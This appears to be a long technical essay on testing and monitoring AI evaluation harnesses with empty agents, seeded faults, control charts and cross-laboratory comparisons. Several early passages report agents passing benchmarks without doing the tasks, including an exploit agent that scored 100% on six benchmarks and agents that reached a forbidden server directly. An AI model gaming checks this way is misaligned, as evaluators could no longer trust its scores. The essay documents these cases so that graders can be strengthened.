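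Some developers now run such agents themselves. *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, reports that an agent which gives one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools passes none of its 397 validation tasks. But a harness can still reward an agent for doing nothing. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests AI scientists on synthetic medical data, and one of its simulated worlds contains no drug targets. An agent that nominates none in that world earns 15 points for restraint, and the harness scores a missing submission as an empty one. Six of the eight runs that earned those 15 points had submitted nothing.

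An agent that acts at random can reveal faults that an idle one cannot. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, ran a script that pressed random valid keys ten times on each task. An audit found four scoring criteria that random responding passed too easily, and the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. In the latest version, the script still averages 31.31 overall, partly because it gets full marks for reaching the end of each experiment. Readers need that figure to interpret a real agent's score.

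In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a script that tried to book every request scored a perfect 1.00 because a separate module blocked the invalid bookings, so the score measured the module rather than the agent.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own findings and earlier reports. It covers whether only a capable agent can complete a task, whether the grader detects success, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found task problems in seven, grading problems in seven and reporting problems in all ten. They also used it to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build. The table below lists some of the errors they measured and, for each, a known case that could have exposed it.

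| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores | Known case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | Accepts irrelevant extra text and, on some tasks, empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Empty agent; a reply that lists every possible answer |
| KernelBench | Varies the numbers in the test data but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high | Code that fails on other shapes |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changed websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low | Reference solution, rerun regularly |
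| CVE-Bench, one attack type | Looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high | An attack whose command never runs |

The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit. Thirteen of 46 is 28%, so a loss of 28 points means the tested agent would have solved every broken task.

The checklist also recommends an automatic reference solver. While working on that item for CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack, in which a web application has to contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server directly because it was on the same network. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%.

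Running known cases does not replace deliberately attacking a benchmark. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to exploit weaknesses scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task.

### A grader that overwrote the agent's work

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) measured the effect of another fault in tau-bench. The grader resets the database and replays the reference solution to work out what the database should contain after a task, but it never restores the agent's version. The first score is unaffected because the grader has already recorded the agent's result. But if a harness grades the run again after the session, as Chen's own harness did, it checks the database left by the reference solution and gives the agent credit for it. Users had already reported the side effect on GitHub, but not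 how much it could change scores.

Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 runs in a clean database, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The result changed from pass to fail in 1,244 runs, and no run changed from fail to pass. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place with 98.0% to third with 64.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% but moved into first place, though its margin over Qwen3.8-Max could be due to chance.

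A single empty run would have exposed the fault. Chen constructed one in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye. The faulty version's database check passed the run, and the repaired version's check failed it. The test has to go through the whole harness because the grader's first verdict was correct.

### Testing the checks with seeded faults

If checks find no faults, either the harness is sound or the checks are too weak. To find out which, evaluators can insert known faults into a copy of the harness and count how many the checks detect. Software engineers call this mutation testing. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to the 1970s and cites a 2014 study in which detecting inserted faults correlated with detecting real ones.

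Chen wrote 21 faulty versions of a grader and tried each on tau-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial benchmark, making 63 combinations. In 57 of these, separate probes could distinguish the faulty version from the working one. Chen's eight checks detected 54 of the 57 and raised no alarm on the working grader. The most useful check tested whether the grader failed runs that lacked the required actions, and it alone detected 15 of the combinations. Only the check on alternative spellings detected another five.

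The reference solution caught no faults that the other checks missed, probably because the faults Chen chose did not include a broken task environment like OSWorld's. Because Chen chose the faults, 54 out of 57 can't be taken as the detection rate for unknown faults.

All three misses involved a grader that suppressed its own error messages. The check for this fault relied on error messages, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Evaluators could avoid such misses by treating an unexpected "not applicable" as an alarm.

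The checks also missed a weakness in how tau-bench matches numbers. The benchmark accepts a required number that appears inside a longer one, so 1250 could pass when the correct answer is 125. Chen's set contained correct answers in unusual forms, but a good set also needs wrong answers that are nearly right, and Chen's had none.

Seeded faults can also test AI judges. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) introduced errors into software design diagrams and counted how many each judge detected. This method and human annotation led to the same conclusions about how the prompts and models performed. It could not measure how often a judge flags a correct diagram, so people still had to check for false alarms.

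### How many known cases are enough

Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of a harness's outputs, and the check set is a random sample of n such outputs. The chance that the sample contains no affected output is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of outputs affected | Cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
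| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small f, the answer is close to 3/f.

Evaluators can miss a fault even when the check set includes a case it affects. Suppose an extractor loses 2% of answers and the harness counts them as wrong. If 40% of the stored answers were already wrong, losing those doesn't change their grades. The fault then changes only 1.2% of the grades, and the set needs 249 cases instead of 149. If the evaluators also compare the extracted answers, 149 cases are enough.

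With a pinned model, a fault that affects 2% of outputs changes the score by at most 2 points. Normal variation between runs may hide a change that small, in which case evaluators have to chart the scores over time to detect it.

The formula applies to random samples. Thirteen deliberately chosen formats can expose a rare fault that would not show up in hundreds of random outputs, but only if someone suspected that kind of fault. Evaluators therefore also need random cases to catch faults they did not anticipate.

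### Commutability

A random sample of old outputs represents only the models that produced them. Hospital laboratories have a similar problem with the control materials they use to check their analysers. Manufacturers often freeze-dry or stabilise these materials so that they keep, but this can change how they react in a particular test. Two analysers may then agree on the control but disagree on patients' blood. A control material is commutable if results from different methods have the same relationship on it as on real patient samples. NIST's *SOP 17* (2019), a procedure for calibration laboratories, has a related but simpler requirement that check standards should be similar in material and design to the items customers send in.

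A harness's check set can lose this property even if the set doesn't change. If its outputs come from models that reply with a single letter, it doesn't test how the extractor handles a long chain of reasoning or a boxed answer. On CORE-Bench, many grading errors appeared only once agents were strong enough to solve tasks in unexpected ways. Even recent stored outputs would not have exposed the problem with RedSage-Bench's newline stop sequence, because it caused errors during generation. Running a pinned model would have exposed it only if that model, like Qwen3.6, began its replies with a block of reasoning.

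Evaluators can test for commutability by having people grade a sample of a new model's outputs, then comparing the harness's error rate on that sample with its error rate on the stored outputs. Suppose the harness disagrees with the human grades on 2 of 150 stored outputs but on 14 of 150 new ones. The difference is 8 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so the stored outputs are a poor guide to how accurately the harness grades the new model.

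### Refreshing the set without losing continuity

A check set needs new cases as models change. But if evaluators replace the whole set at once, they can't tell whether a change in the results comes from the harness or from the new cases. It is safer to keep a fixed core of old cases and add a dated block for each new model or style of answer. A block of about 149 randomly chosen outputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one output with a fault that affects 2% of that model's outputs. If a person needs two minutes to grade each output, grading a block takes about five hours.

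Evaluators should run the core and the new block through the same version of the harness and record the results separately. Suppose the harness's grades match the human grades on 99% of the core and 94% of the new block. That gap comes from the cases, since the harness was the same for both. If the match rate on the core later falls to 96%, the harness has changed. Evaluators should retire an old block only after they have a few such parallel results. When they correct a human grade, they should keep the original next to it. Chen's published data, for example, includes both the original and corrected results of every run.

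### Is this just software testing?

Many of these checks are ordinary software tests. Chen, working from software engineering rather than metrology, argues that a grader is software and needs the same tests as other software. Two of Chen's checks look for unwanted changes to the database and could run automatically whenever someone edits the harness. Software engineers are also familiar with the empty agent, the reference solution and seeded faults, and can use them without knowing measurement theory.

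Running check standards requires access to the parts of the benchmark needed to determine the correct result. Chen could not apply the method to AppWorld, another agent benchmark, because an outside harness could not reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's records.

Measurement science is more useful where there is no exact expected output. A pinned model's score varies between runs, so evaluators need to measure that variation before they can say which changes are too large. Laboratories also ask where a reference value came from and whether the people who assigned it could share a bias. The same questions apply to human and AI-generated grades. Laboratories use blind submission, in which the analyst does not know the expected value. Evaluators can do the same by mixing check cases with ordinary ones and hiding the expected grades from human and AI graders.

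Commutability may be the most valuable addition. A software test normally stays valid until the code's specification changes, but a check set can become outdated even if neither the harness nor its specification has changed, because new models write differently.

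## Control charts: noticing when the harness has changed

A harness can pass every check in January and measure differently by June because someone has edited its code or a provider has updated the judge. SPC for Excel's *How to Monitor Measurement Systems Over Time* explains that a gauge R&R study shows a factory gauge's best-case performance at one moment, and that only measuring a check standard at regular intervals shows what happens afterwards. A check standard's score varies a little from run to run even when nothing has changed, so a control chart provides a rule for deciding which variations to investigate.

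### Common and special causes

The physicist Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart in the 1920s, distinguished two kinds of causes of variation. Common causes are the many small influences present in every run, such as the random choice of tokens. Special causes are particular events, such as a new stop sequence or a misconfigured server.

To make a chart, evaluators run the check standard perhaps 20 times while they believe the harness is working, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results. The procedure in NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* also removes bad observations from this baseline and recalculates. Each new result then goes on a plot in order of time, with a centre line at μ and control limits at

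μ ± 3σ

Shewhart set the control limits at three standard deviations from the mean to balance missed changes against false alarms, according to JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation*. If the results follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance.

The average run length is the average number of results it takes to get an alarm. Analyse-it, a maker of statistics software, calculates that with three-sigma limits it is 1/0.0027, or about 370, if nothing has changed. A harness that runs its check standard daily would therefore have about one false alarm a year. Two-sigma limits would catch changes sooner but would also give a false alarm about every 22 runs. After a real change, the average run length depends on the size of the change and should be as short as possible.

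Results can stay inside the limits and still show a problem. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* gives the example of 30 points, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last five below it.

### Charting a rate

Many harness faults show up as a proportion, such as the share of invalid responses. For a usual proportion p and n outputs per run, Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)* gives the standard deviation as √(p(1 − p)/n), so the limits are

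p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 1% of responses are usually invalid and each run has 1,000 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points and the upper limit is 1.94%, so 20 or more invalid responses raise an alarm. If a fault doubles the rate to 2%, slightly more than half of all runs will exceed the limit, so the alarm should come within about two runs. A rise to 1.5% would take about eight runs to detect.

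The lower limit is 0.06%, so a run with no invalid responses also raises an alarm. This is useful because a sudden drop to zero may mean someone has added a default value for missing answers.

### A fixed question set needs its own limits

Suppose the check standard is a pinned model that usually gets 62% of 500 questions right. The same formula gives

3 × √(0.62 × 0.38/500) = 6.5 percentage points

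so the limits would be 55.5% and 68.5%. A fault that costs two points would stay well inside them. Even if the scores really varied as much as the formula assumes, the chart would take about 53 runs on average to raise an alarm.

On a fixed question set, they vary less. The binomial formula requires every item in a sample to have the same chance of failing, as SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* explains. Test questions don't meet this condition, since a model nearly always gets some of them right and others wrong. If p_i is the chance of a right answer to question i, and the answers are independent, the variance of the score is

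Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / n²

Questions that the pinned model always answers correctly or always misses add nothing to the variance of its score. Suppose it always answers 280 of the 500 questions correctly, always misses 160, and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its average score is still 62%, but the standard deviation is √(60 × 0.25)/500, or 0.77 points, so the three-sigma limits are 2.3 points either side of the average. A two-point loss then raises an alarm after about three runs. The binomial limits are more than eight of these standard deviations from the centre, so the same loss would practically never raise an alarm with them.

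*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) had successive versions of several models grade the relevance of search results, and compared their grades with human ones. Five Gemini Flash versions were each run three times at a temperature of 0, and for each version the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones had a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points. With about half of the grades matching, the binomial formula would give a standard deviation that small only for roughly 250,000 judgments, far more than the test set contains. The share fell from 48.3% with version 3.6 to 45.0% with version 3.7, a drop more than 30 times the standard deviation between repeats.

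Limits for a check standard should come from repeated runs of the same questions. A common estimate of σ is the average absolute difference between successive runs, divided by 1.128. This is safer than the ordinary standard deviation, because a slow drift during the baseline period would inflate the latter. The ordinary standard deviation is uncertain by about 16% when estimated from 20 runs and about 35% from five, so early limits are provisional.

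### Finding small shifts sooner

A Shewhart chart considers only the latest result. Two other charts also use earlier ones, so a small shift that persists adds up.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots

z_i = λx_i + (1 − λ)z_(i−1)

where x_i is the latest result and z_0 is the baseline mean. JMP (in *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*) suggests a λ of about 0.2, which gives the latest result a weight of 20% and the history 80%. After the first few runs, the limits settle at

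μ ± Lσ × √(λ/(2 − λ))

With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the square root is one third, so the limits are one σ from the centre. A lasting shift of one σ therefore moves the average towards the limit, and ordinary noise soon carries it across. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), which uses EWMA charts to detect when a prediction model has stopped fitting its data, suggests setting L by simulation or resampling when the data don't follow a known distribution.

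The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart first converts each result to standard deviations from the baseline, y_i = (x_i − μ)/σ. It then keeps two running totals, for rises and for falls:

C⁺_i = max(0, C⁺_(i−1) + y_i − k)

C⁻_i = max(0, C⁻_(i−1) − y_i − k)

An alarm sounds when either total exceeds h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. While the process is unchanged, subtracting k keeps pushing both totals back towards zero. After a lasting rise of one σ, C⁺ grows by an average of 0.5 per run, so it reaches 5 after about ten runs.

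Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* works through 16 results with a baseline of 0 and a σ of 1, using λ = 0.25. The last five are:

| Run | Result | EWMA | CUSUM (C⁺) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 5.1 |
| Upper limit | 3.0 | 1.13 | 5.0 |

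No single result reaches 3, so a Shewhart chart raises no alarm, but both of the other charts do on run 16. The advantage is largest for small shifts and disappears for big ones. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average run lengths are:

| Lasting shift | Shewhart | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

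Adding rules for suspicious patterns can also let a Shewhart chart detect a one-sigma shift in about ten runs, but JMP warns that these rules greatly increase false alarms.

NIST plotted measurements of a kilogram check standard on a Shewhart chart and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, with limits calculated from data before 1985. When the measurements later shifted by a small, lasting amount, only a few points crossed the Shewhart limits, while the EWMA crossed its limits repeatedly from 1986. Evaluators can plot the same data both ways without collecting more, using the Shewhart chart to detect sudden breakage and an EWMA or cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect small losses.

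### What to chart

The check-standard score covers the whole pipeline but does little to locate a fault. Other indicators take almost no extra work to track, because the harness already has the data.

| Indicator | What a lasting change may mean |
| --- | --- |
| Truncation rate | A lower token limit, a new stop sequence or longer replies |
| Invalid-response rate | The extractor no longer fits the replies; a fall to zero may mean a new default value |
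| Empty outputs | A stop sequence ends replies at once, or reasoning uses up the token limit |
| Identical outputs across repeats | The harness or the service is reusing cached replies |
| Output length | A reasoning setting has been lost, or the prompt template has changed |
| API errors | The provider has changed its interface or limits |
| Judge agreement on stored cases | The judge model or its instructions have changed |
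| Check-standard score | A fault at any stage that affects the pinned model |

Output lengths are usually skewed by a few very long replies, so the median is a better figure to chart than the mean.

A control chart for a model judge should track the number of changed verdicts as well as average agreement with human grades. Yu and colleagues found that replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 raised average agreement, yet the new version got 5.7% of the judgments wrong that the old one had got right. A chart of average agreement alone could show this change as an improvement and miss the new errors.

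The spread of a judge's scores can also change while the other indicators look normal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals an identical score. In an audit of 252 of its replies, all were readable and of ordinary length, with justifications specific to each proposal. Charts of invalid responses and output length would have missed the problem, but a chart of the share of items that receive the most common score would have exposed it in one run.

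None of these charts can reveal a fault that was already present during the baseline runs.

### Is there a stable process to chart?

One objection to control charts is that an AI evaluation has no stable process, so control limits mean nothing. A factory makes the same part for years, but evaluators test a new model every few weeks. Each model's score should differ from the last one's, and its reply length and formatting may too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that a fixed baseline may be inadequate if deployed agents learn, drift or face changing inputs.

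A calibration laboratory receives different objects every day, so it charts repeated measurements of its check standard. Evaluators can monitor a harness the same way, by charting a pinned model's scores on a fixed set of questions. Neither the model nor the questions change, so the baseline remains valid. New models' scores are unsuitable for this because nobody can say what range they should fall in before measuring them, and a jump of ten points may simply be progress.

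Rates of truncation, invalid responses and errors fall between the two. They depend partly on the model, but a harness that suits the model should keep them low. Evaluators can therefore chart them for every run, as long as they treat an alarm as a reason to read the replies, not as proof that the harness is broken.

Suppose the invalid-response rate jumps from 1% to 9% on the first run of a new model. The evaluators should rerun the check standard. If its invalid-response rate has also risen, the harness or the service has probably changed. If it hasn't, they should read a sample of the new model's invalid responses. If some of these contain clear answers, the extractor doesn't suit this model, even though the code hasn't changed. Qwen3.6's score of zero on RedSage-Bench came from a similar mismatch between model and harness.

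If the replies contain no answers because the model refused or rambled, the harness needs no repair. The evaluators should record the reason for the alarm and give the model its own baseline for later runs. They should not add the 9% to the general baseline, because that would widen the limits and hide later faults in other models' runs.

Alarms on the check standard can have legitimate causes too. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists three explanations for a lasting shift: a change in the reference standard, a change in the check standard itself, or a change in procedure. For a harness, these correspond to an edited answer key, new software running the pinned model, and new harness code. If a bug fix raises the score from 62% to 65%, the evaluators should calculate new control limits from runs made after the fix, as NIST recommends after the shift in its kilogram data.

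A dated record of changes makes it much easier to find the cause. Epoch AI keeps one on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In March 2026, for example, Epoch tidied the code that gives tools to recent OpenAI models, raised the version number to 2.0.3 and said it did not expect existing scores to change. Running a check standard before and after such an edit would test that expectation.

A deliberate switch to a new judge will almost certainly set off an alarm. Zhang and Yang propose deciding how to respond by scoring a set of stored cases with both the old and new judges, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, evaluators should not use it. If its ranking of the cases differs from the old judge's by more than its own rankings vary between repeat runs, they need to rescore the old items. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, they can adjust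 the scale. Zhang and Yang fixed the thresholds after seeing part of their data, though the rule then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

The stored cases have to resemble the real ones. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on cases that Zhang and Yang constructed, but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference that could be chance.

### Many charts and uneven data

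A harness that charts eight indicators on each of 20 benchmarks has 160 charts. If they are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a full round of runs is

1 − 0.9973¹⁶⁰ = 35%

People soon ignore alarms that are usually false. Widening the limits to 4.3σ would bring the combined false-alarm rate back to about 0.27%, but a Shewhart chart would then take about 93 runs instead of six to detect a 2σ shift. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests using CUSUM or EWMA charts for an AI judge's errors, and limiting the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. Evaluators can also rerun the benchmark before investigating, since a chance alarm is unlikely to repeat. Related charts often move together, which helps identify the cause. For example, an outage may raise API errors, empty outputs and invalid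 responses at once.

Data can also vary more than the binomial formula allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Faults on a busy server come in clusters, for instance, so one bad hour can spoil dozens of replies. Suppose the underlying invalid-response rate averages 1% but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 1,000 outputs per run, the total standard deviation is

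√(0.31² + 0.5²) = 0.59 points

The upper limit of 1.94% is then only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one run in 18 raises a false alarm. Larger runs raise false alarms more often. With 10,000 outputs, the binomial limit tightens to 1.3%, and more than a quarter of ordinary runs exceed it. The remedy is to treat each run's rate as a single measurement and estimate σ from the differences between runs, as with a fixed question set, where the formula gave limits that were too wide.

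### Uses in AI evaluation

There is little evidence that these methods catch real harness faults. Zhao and colleagues found that few harnesses alert users when scores drop, and no published study appears to have charted a complete harness with a check standard and reported what the chart caught. The closest examples track coding agents and AI judges.

Marginlab's public tracker of Claude Code gives the agent 50 tasks a day from a selected part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a software engineering benchmark, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. A change counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350, or 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks over about a month. The daily threshold is close to what the binomial formula gives at 95% confidence for a score near 50%. Checking such a threshold every day would produce a false alarm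 about every 20 days.

The tracker can therefore detect a large drop overnight or a small drop over a month, but not a small drop that lasts two days. Faults can be that short: Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code's harness on January 26, 2026, and rolled it back on January 28. Two days of testing cover 100 tasks, for which the binomial threshold is about 10 points. A larger sample would help, but the daily 50 tasks already cost an estimated $100 to $150 at API prices.

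Some of the tasks probably don't help detect a change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. A task that always fails doesn't cause false alarms, but it can't show a decline either. If 15 of the 50 tasks always failed, a 10-point drop on the others would lower the overall score by only 7 points.

The tracker runs Claude Code as customers get it, so a change in the model, the agent's software or the servers could set off an alarm. That suits customers, who care about the combined result, but an evaluator needs to know which part changed.

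*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that use an AI judge to monitor a product. If scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's system keeps a fixed set of items with human scores and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

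Li replaces control limits with a betting scheme. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has changed. After each rescored item,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + bet × deviation from baseline)

If the judge hasn't changed, the deviations average zero and the gambler can't profit in the long run. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often anyone checks it. A control chart, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

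The scheme detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the scheme identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, a significance test at the 5% level repeated on a rolling window, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li also tested a conventional method, the Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to CUSUM. With its threshold set to meet the same limit on false alarms, it detected the switch of judge only 8% of the time. The switch had raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each observation was a single item, so the shift was probably small compared with the variation between items. Charting the average over the whole set would remove that variation, because every average would contain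 the same items, but each point would require more calls to the judge.

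## Comparing harnesses and laboratories on the same models

A control chart can show that a harness has changed, but not that it was wrong from the start, because the chart's centre line would be wrong too. Another laboratory's result for the same model can reveal such an error. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same item with their own staff and equipment. If the organiser also judges each result against limits set in advance, the comparison is a proficiency test.

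### Scoring a laboratory

The organiser first needs an assigned value, X, which is the best available estimate of the right result. It can come from a reference laboratory, from the way the organiser made the sample, or from the participants' own results, often their median. A laboratory that reports x gets a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond ±3 calls for action. The E_n score instead takes account of the uncertainty each side claims:

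E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

U_x and U_X are roughly the half-widths of the 95% intervals around the laboratory's result and the assigned value. If E_n is between −1 and 1, the stated uncertainties can explain the difference.

Suppose four laboratories run the same downloaded model on the same 500 questions. The assigned value is 62.0% ± 0.8 points, and σ is 1.5 points.

| Laboratory | Score | Claimed uncertainty | z | E_n |
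| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62.8% | ±1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 64.0% | ±0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| C | 57.0% | ±1.6 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| D | 57.0% | ±6.0 | −3.3 | −0.8 |

B's result is close enough for the purpose, but its error bars are too narrow. C and D have the same error, and D passes on E_n only because its stated uncertainty is so large. If C's error comes from a bias in its harness, such as a faulty stop sequence, reruns will not reveal it, but the other laboratories' results give C a reason to look for one.

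This test fails when laboratories share code. If eight of ten laboratories use a library with a bug that lowers scores by 5 points, they report 62% while the other two report the correct 67%. The median is 62%, so the eight get z-scores near 0, and the test flags only the two correct laboratories, which get z-scores of 3.3.

Evaluators often share code. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, recommends established frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce the errors evaluators make when writing their own software. This is sensible advice for a single evaluator, but when several evaluators use the same framework, their agreement is weaker evidence that their results are correct. A comparison therefore needs at least one harness whose developers wrote its prompts,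 extractor and grader independently of the others.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

An accidental comparison of this kind took place in 2023, when users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU than in the LLaMA paper. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, LLaMA's developers had adapted the original code from the benchmark's creators, while the leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face tested eight models with both implementations and with Stanford's HELM. Five of them show the pattern:

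| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's harness ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the other two ranked LLaMA-65B higher. EleutherAI's harness also lowered the strong models' scores and raised those of the weakest, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the eight models from 38 points to 19.

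The prompts differed only slightly. EleutherAI's left out the line that named the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options, for example. The scoring rules differed more:

- **Original code:** compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest.
- **HELM:** takes the most likely token from the model's whole vocabulary, which has to be the right letter.
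- **EleutherAI (January 2023 version):** compares the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter and text.

The probability of a full answer depends partly on how natural its wording is, so scoring by it can lower the result for a model that picks the right letter and raise it for one that cannot use the letters at all. This fits the pattern in the table. Hugging Face did not test the prompts and scoring rules separately, but the scoring rules cannot explain all the differences. With identical prompts, HELM's score could never exceed the original code's, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Yet Falcon-40B scored 1.3 points higher on HELM, so the prompt, the order of the worked examples or some other detail must also have affected its score.

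None of the three scores is the true one, because the name "MMLU" alone did not specify a procedure. Chemists have the same problem with quantities such as dietary fibre, where the result depends on the procedure, so they specify the procedure along with the quantity.

Contributors to EleutherAI's harness changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. The problems with DROP, GSM8K and the maths grader came later, and Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025.

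### METR's change of harness

In January 2026, METR moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. This makes it less likely that only one of the harnesses has a very large fault. But METR changed its tasks at the same time, so the effects of the two changes could have cancelled out.

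The old intervals are also a weak test because they are so wide. Much of that width comes from the choice of tasks, a source of variation that cancels if both harnesses run the same tasks.

For example, suppose a model attempts 150 tasks once on each harness. The new harness turns 12 successes into failures and 2 failures into successes, a net loss of 6.7 percentage points. If METR treated the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.8 points, and the loss would be consistent with chance. But if only chance were involved, about as many tasks should change in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. METR would therefore learn much more about the harness by running a few models through both harnesses on unchanged tasks than it can from the 14 new estimates.

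### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network's members have run three joint testing exercises since November 2024. The third, which had two strands, tested AI agents mainly to improve the testing methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's strand, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two judge models marked each run as a pass if the agent behaved safely, and human annotators marked the same runs without the judges' verdicts shown alongside.

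Singapore ran all the main tests on Moonshot, so this strand compared judges with people, not one harness with another. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which summarises both strands, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such wide ranges, since a rate based on 156 tasks has a standard error of only 3 or 4 percentage points. But the annotators also changed with the language, and some more readily marked runs "not applicable", which removed those runs from the calculation. The differences therefore don't only reflect how well the judges handle each language.

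In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Errors of this size matter because the weaker agent's average pass rate was about 23% and the stronger one's about 46%. A judge that wrongly passed another 23% of the weaker agent's runs would make the two look equally safe.

Some of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions. The judges had to decide whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew. They wrongly labelled a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute wrote an alternative prompt without that question. An early version of the main prompt had listed only ways to fail, which led judges to flag some successful runs as failures.

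The UK's strand, on cybersecurity, was closer to an interlaboratory comparison. Institutes from the UK and Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two models on two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. To keep their set-ups consistent, they began with the same temperature (0.7), ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied different settings. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's barely changed, so UK AISI recommends testing settings on a few tasks for each model before a full run. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.

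The agents also ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores.

### One open-weight model on many servers

Any company can host a model with downloadable weights, so evaluators can compare the same model on different servers. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models (and unrelated to the Moonshot harness), began publishing such comparisons after users complained that Kimi K2 called tools unreliably on some services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. Its main measure is whether the model decides to call a tool, such as a search function, on the same requests:

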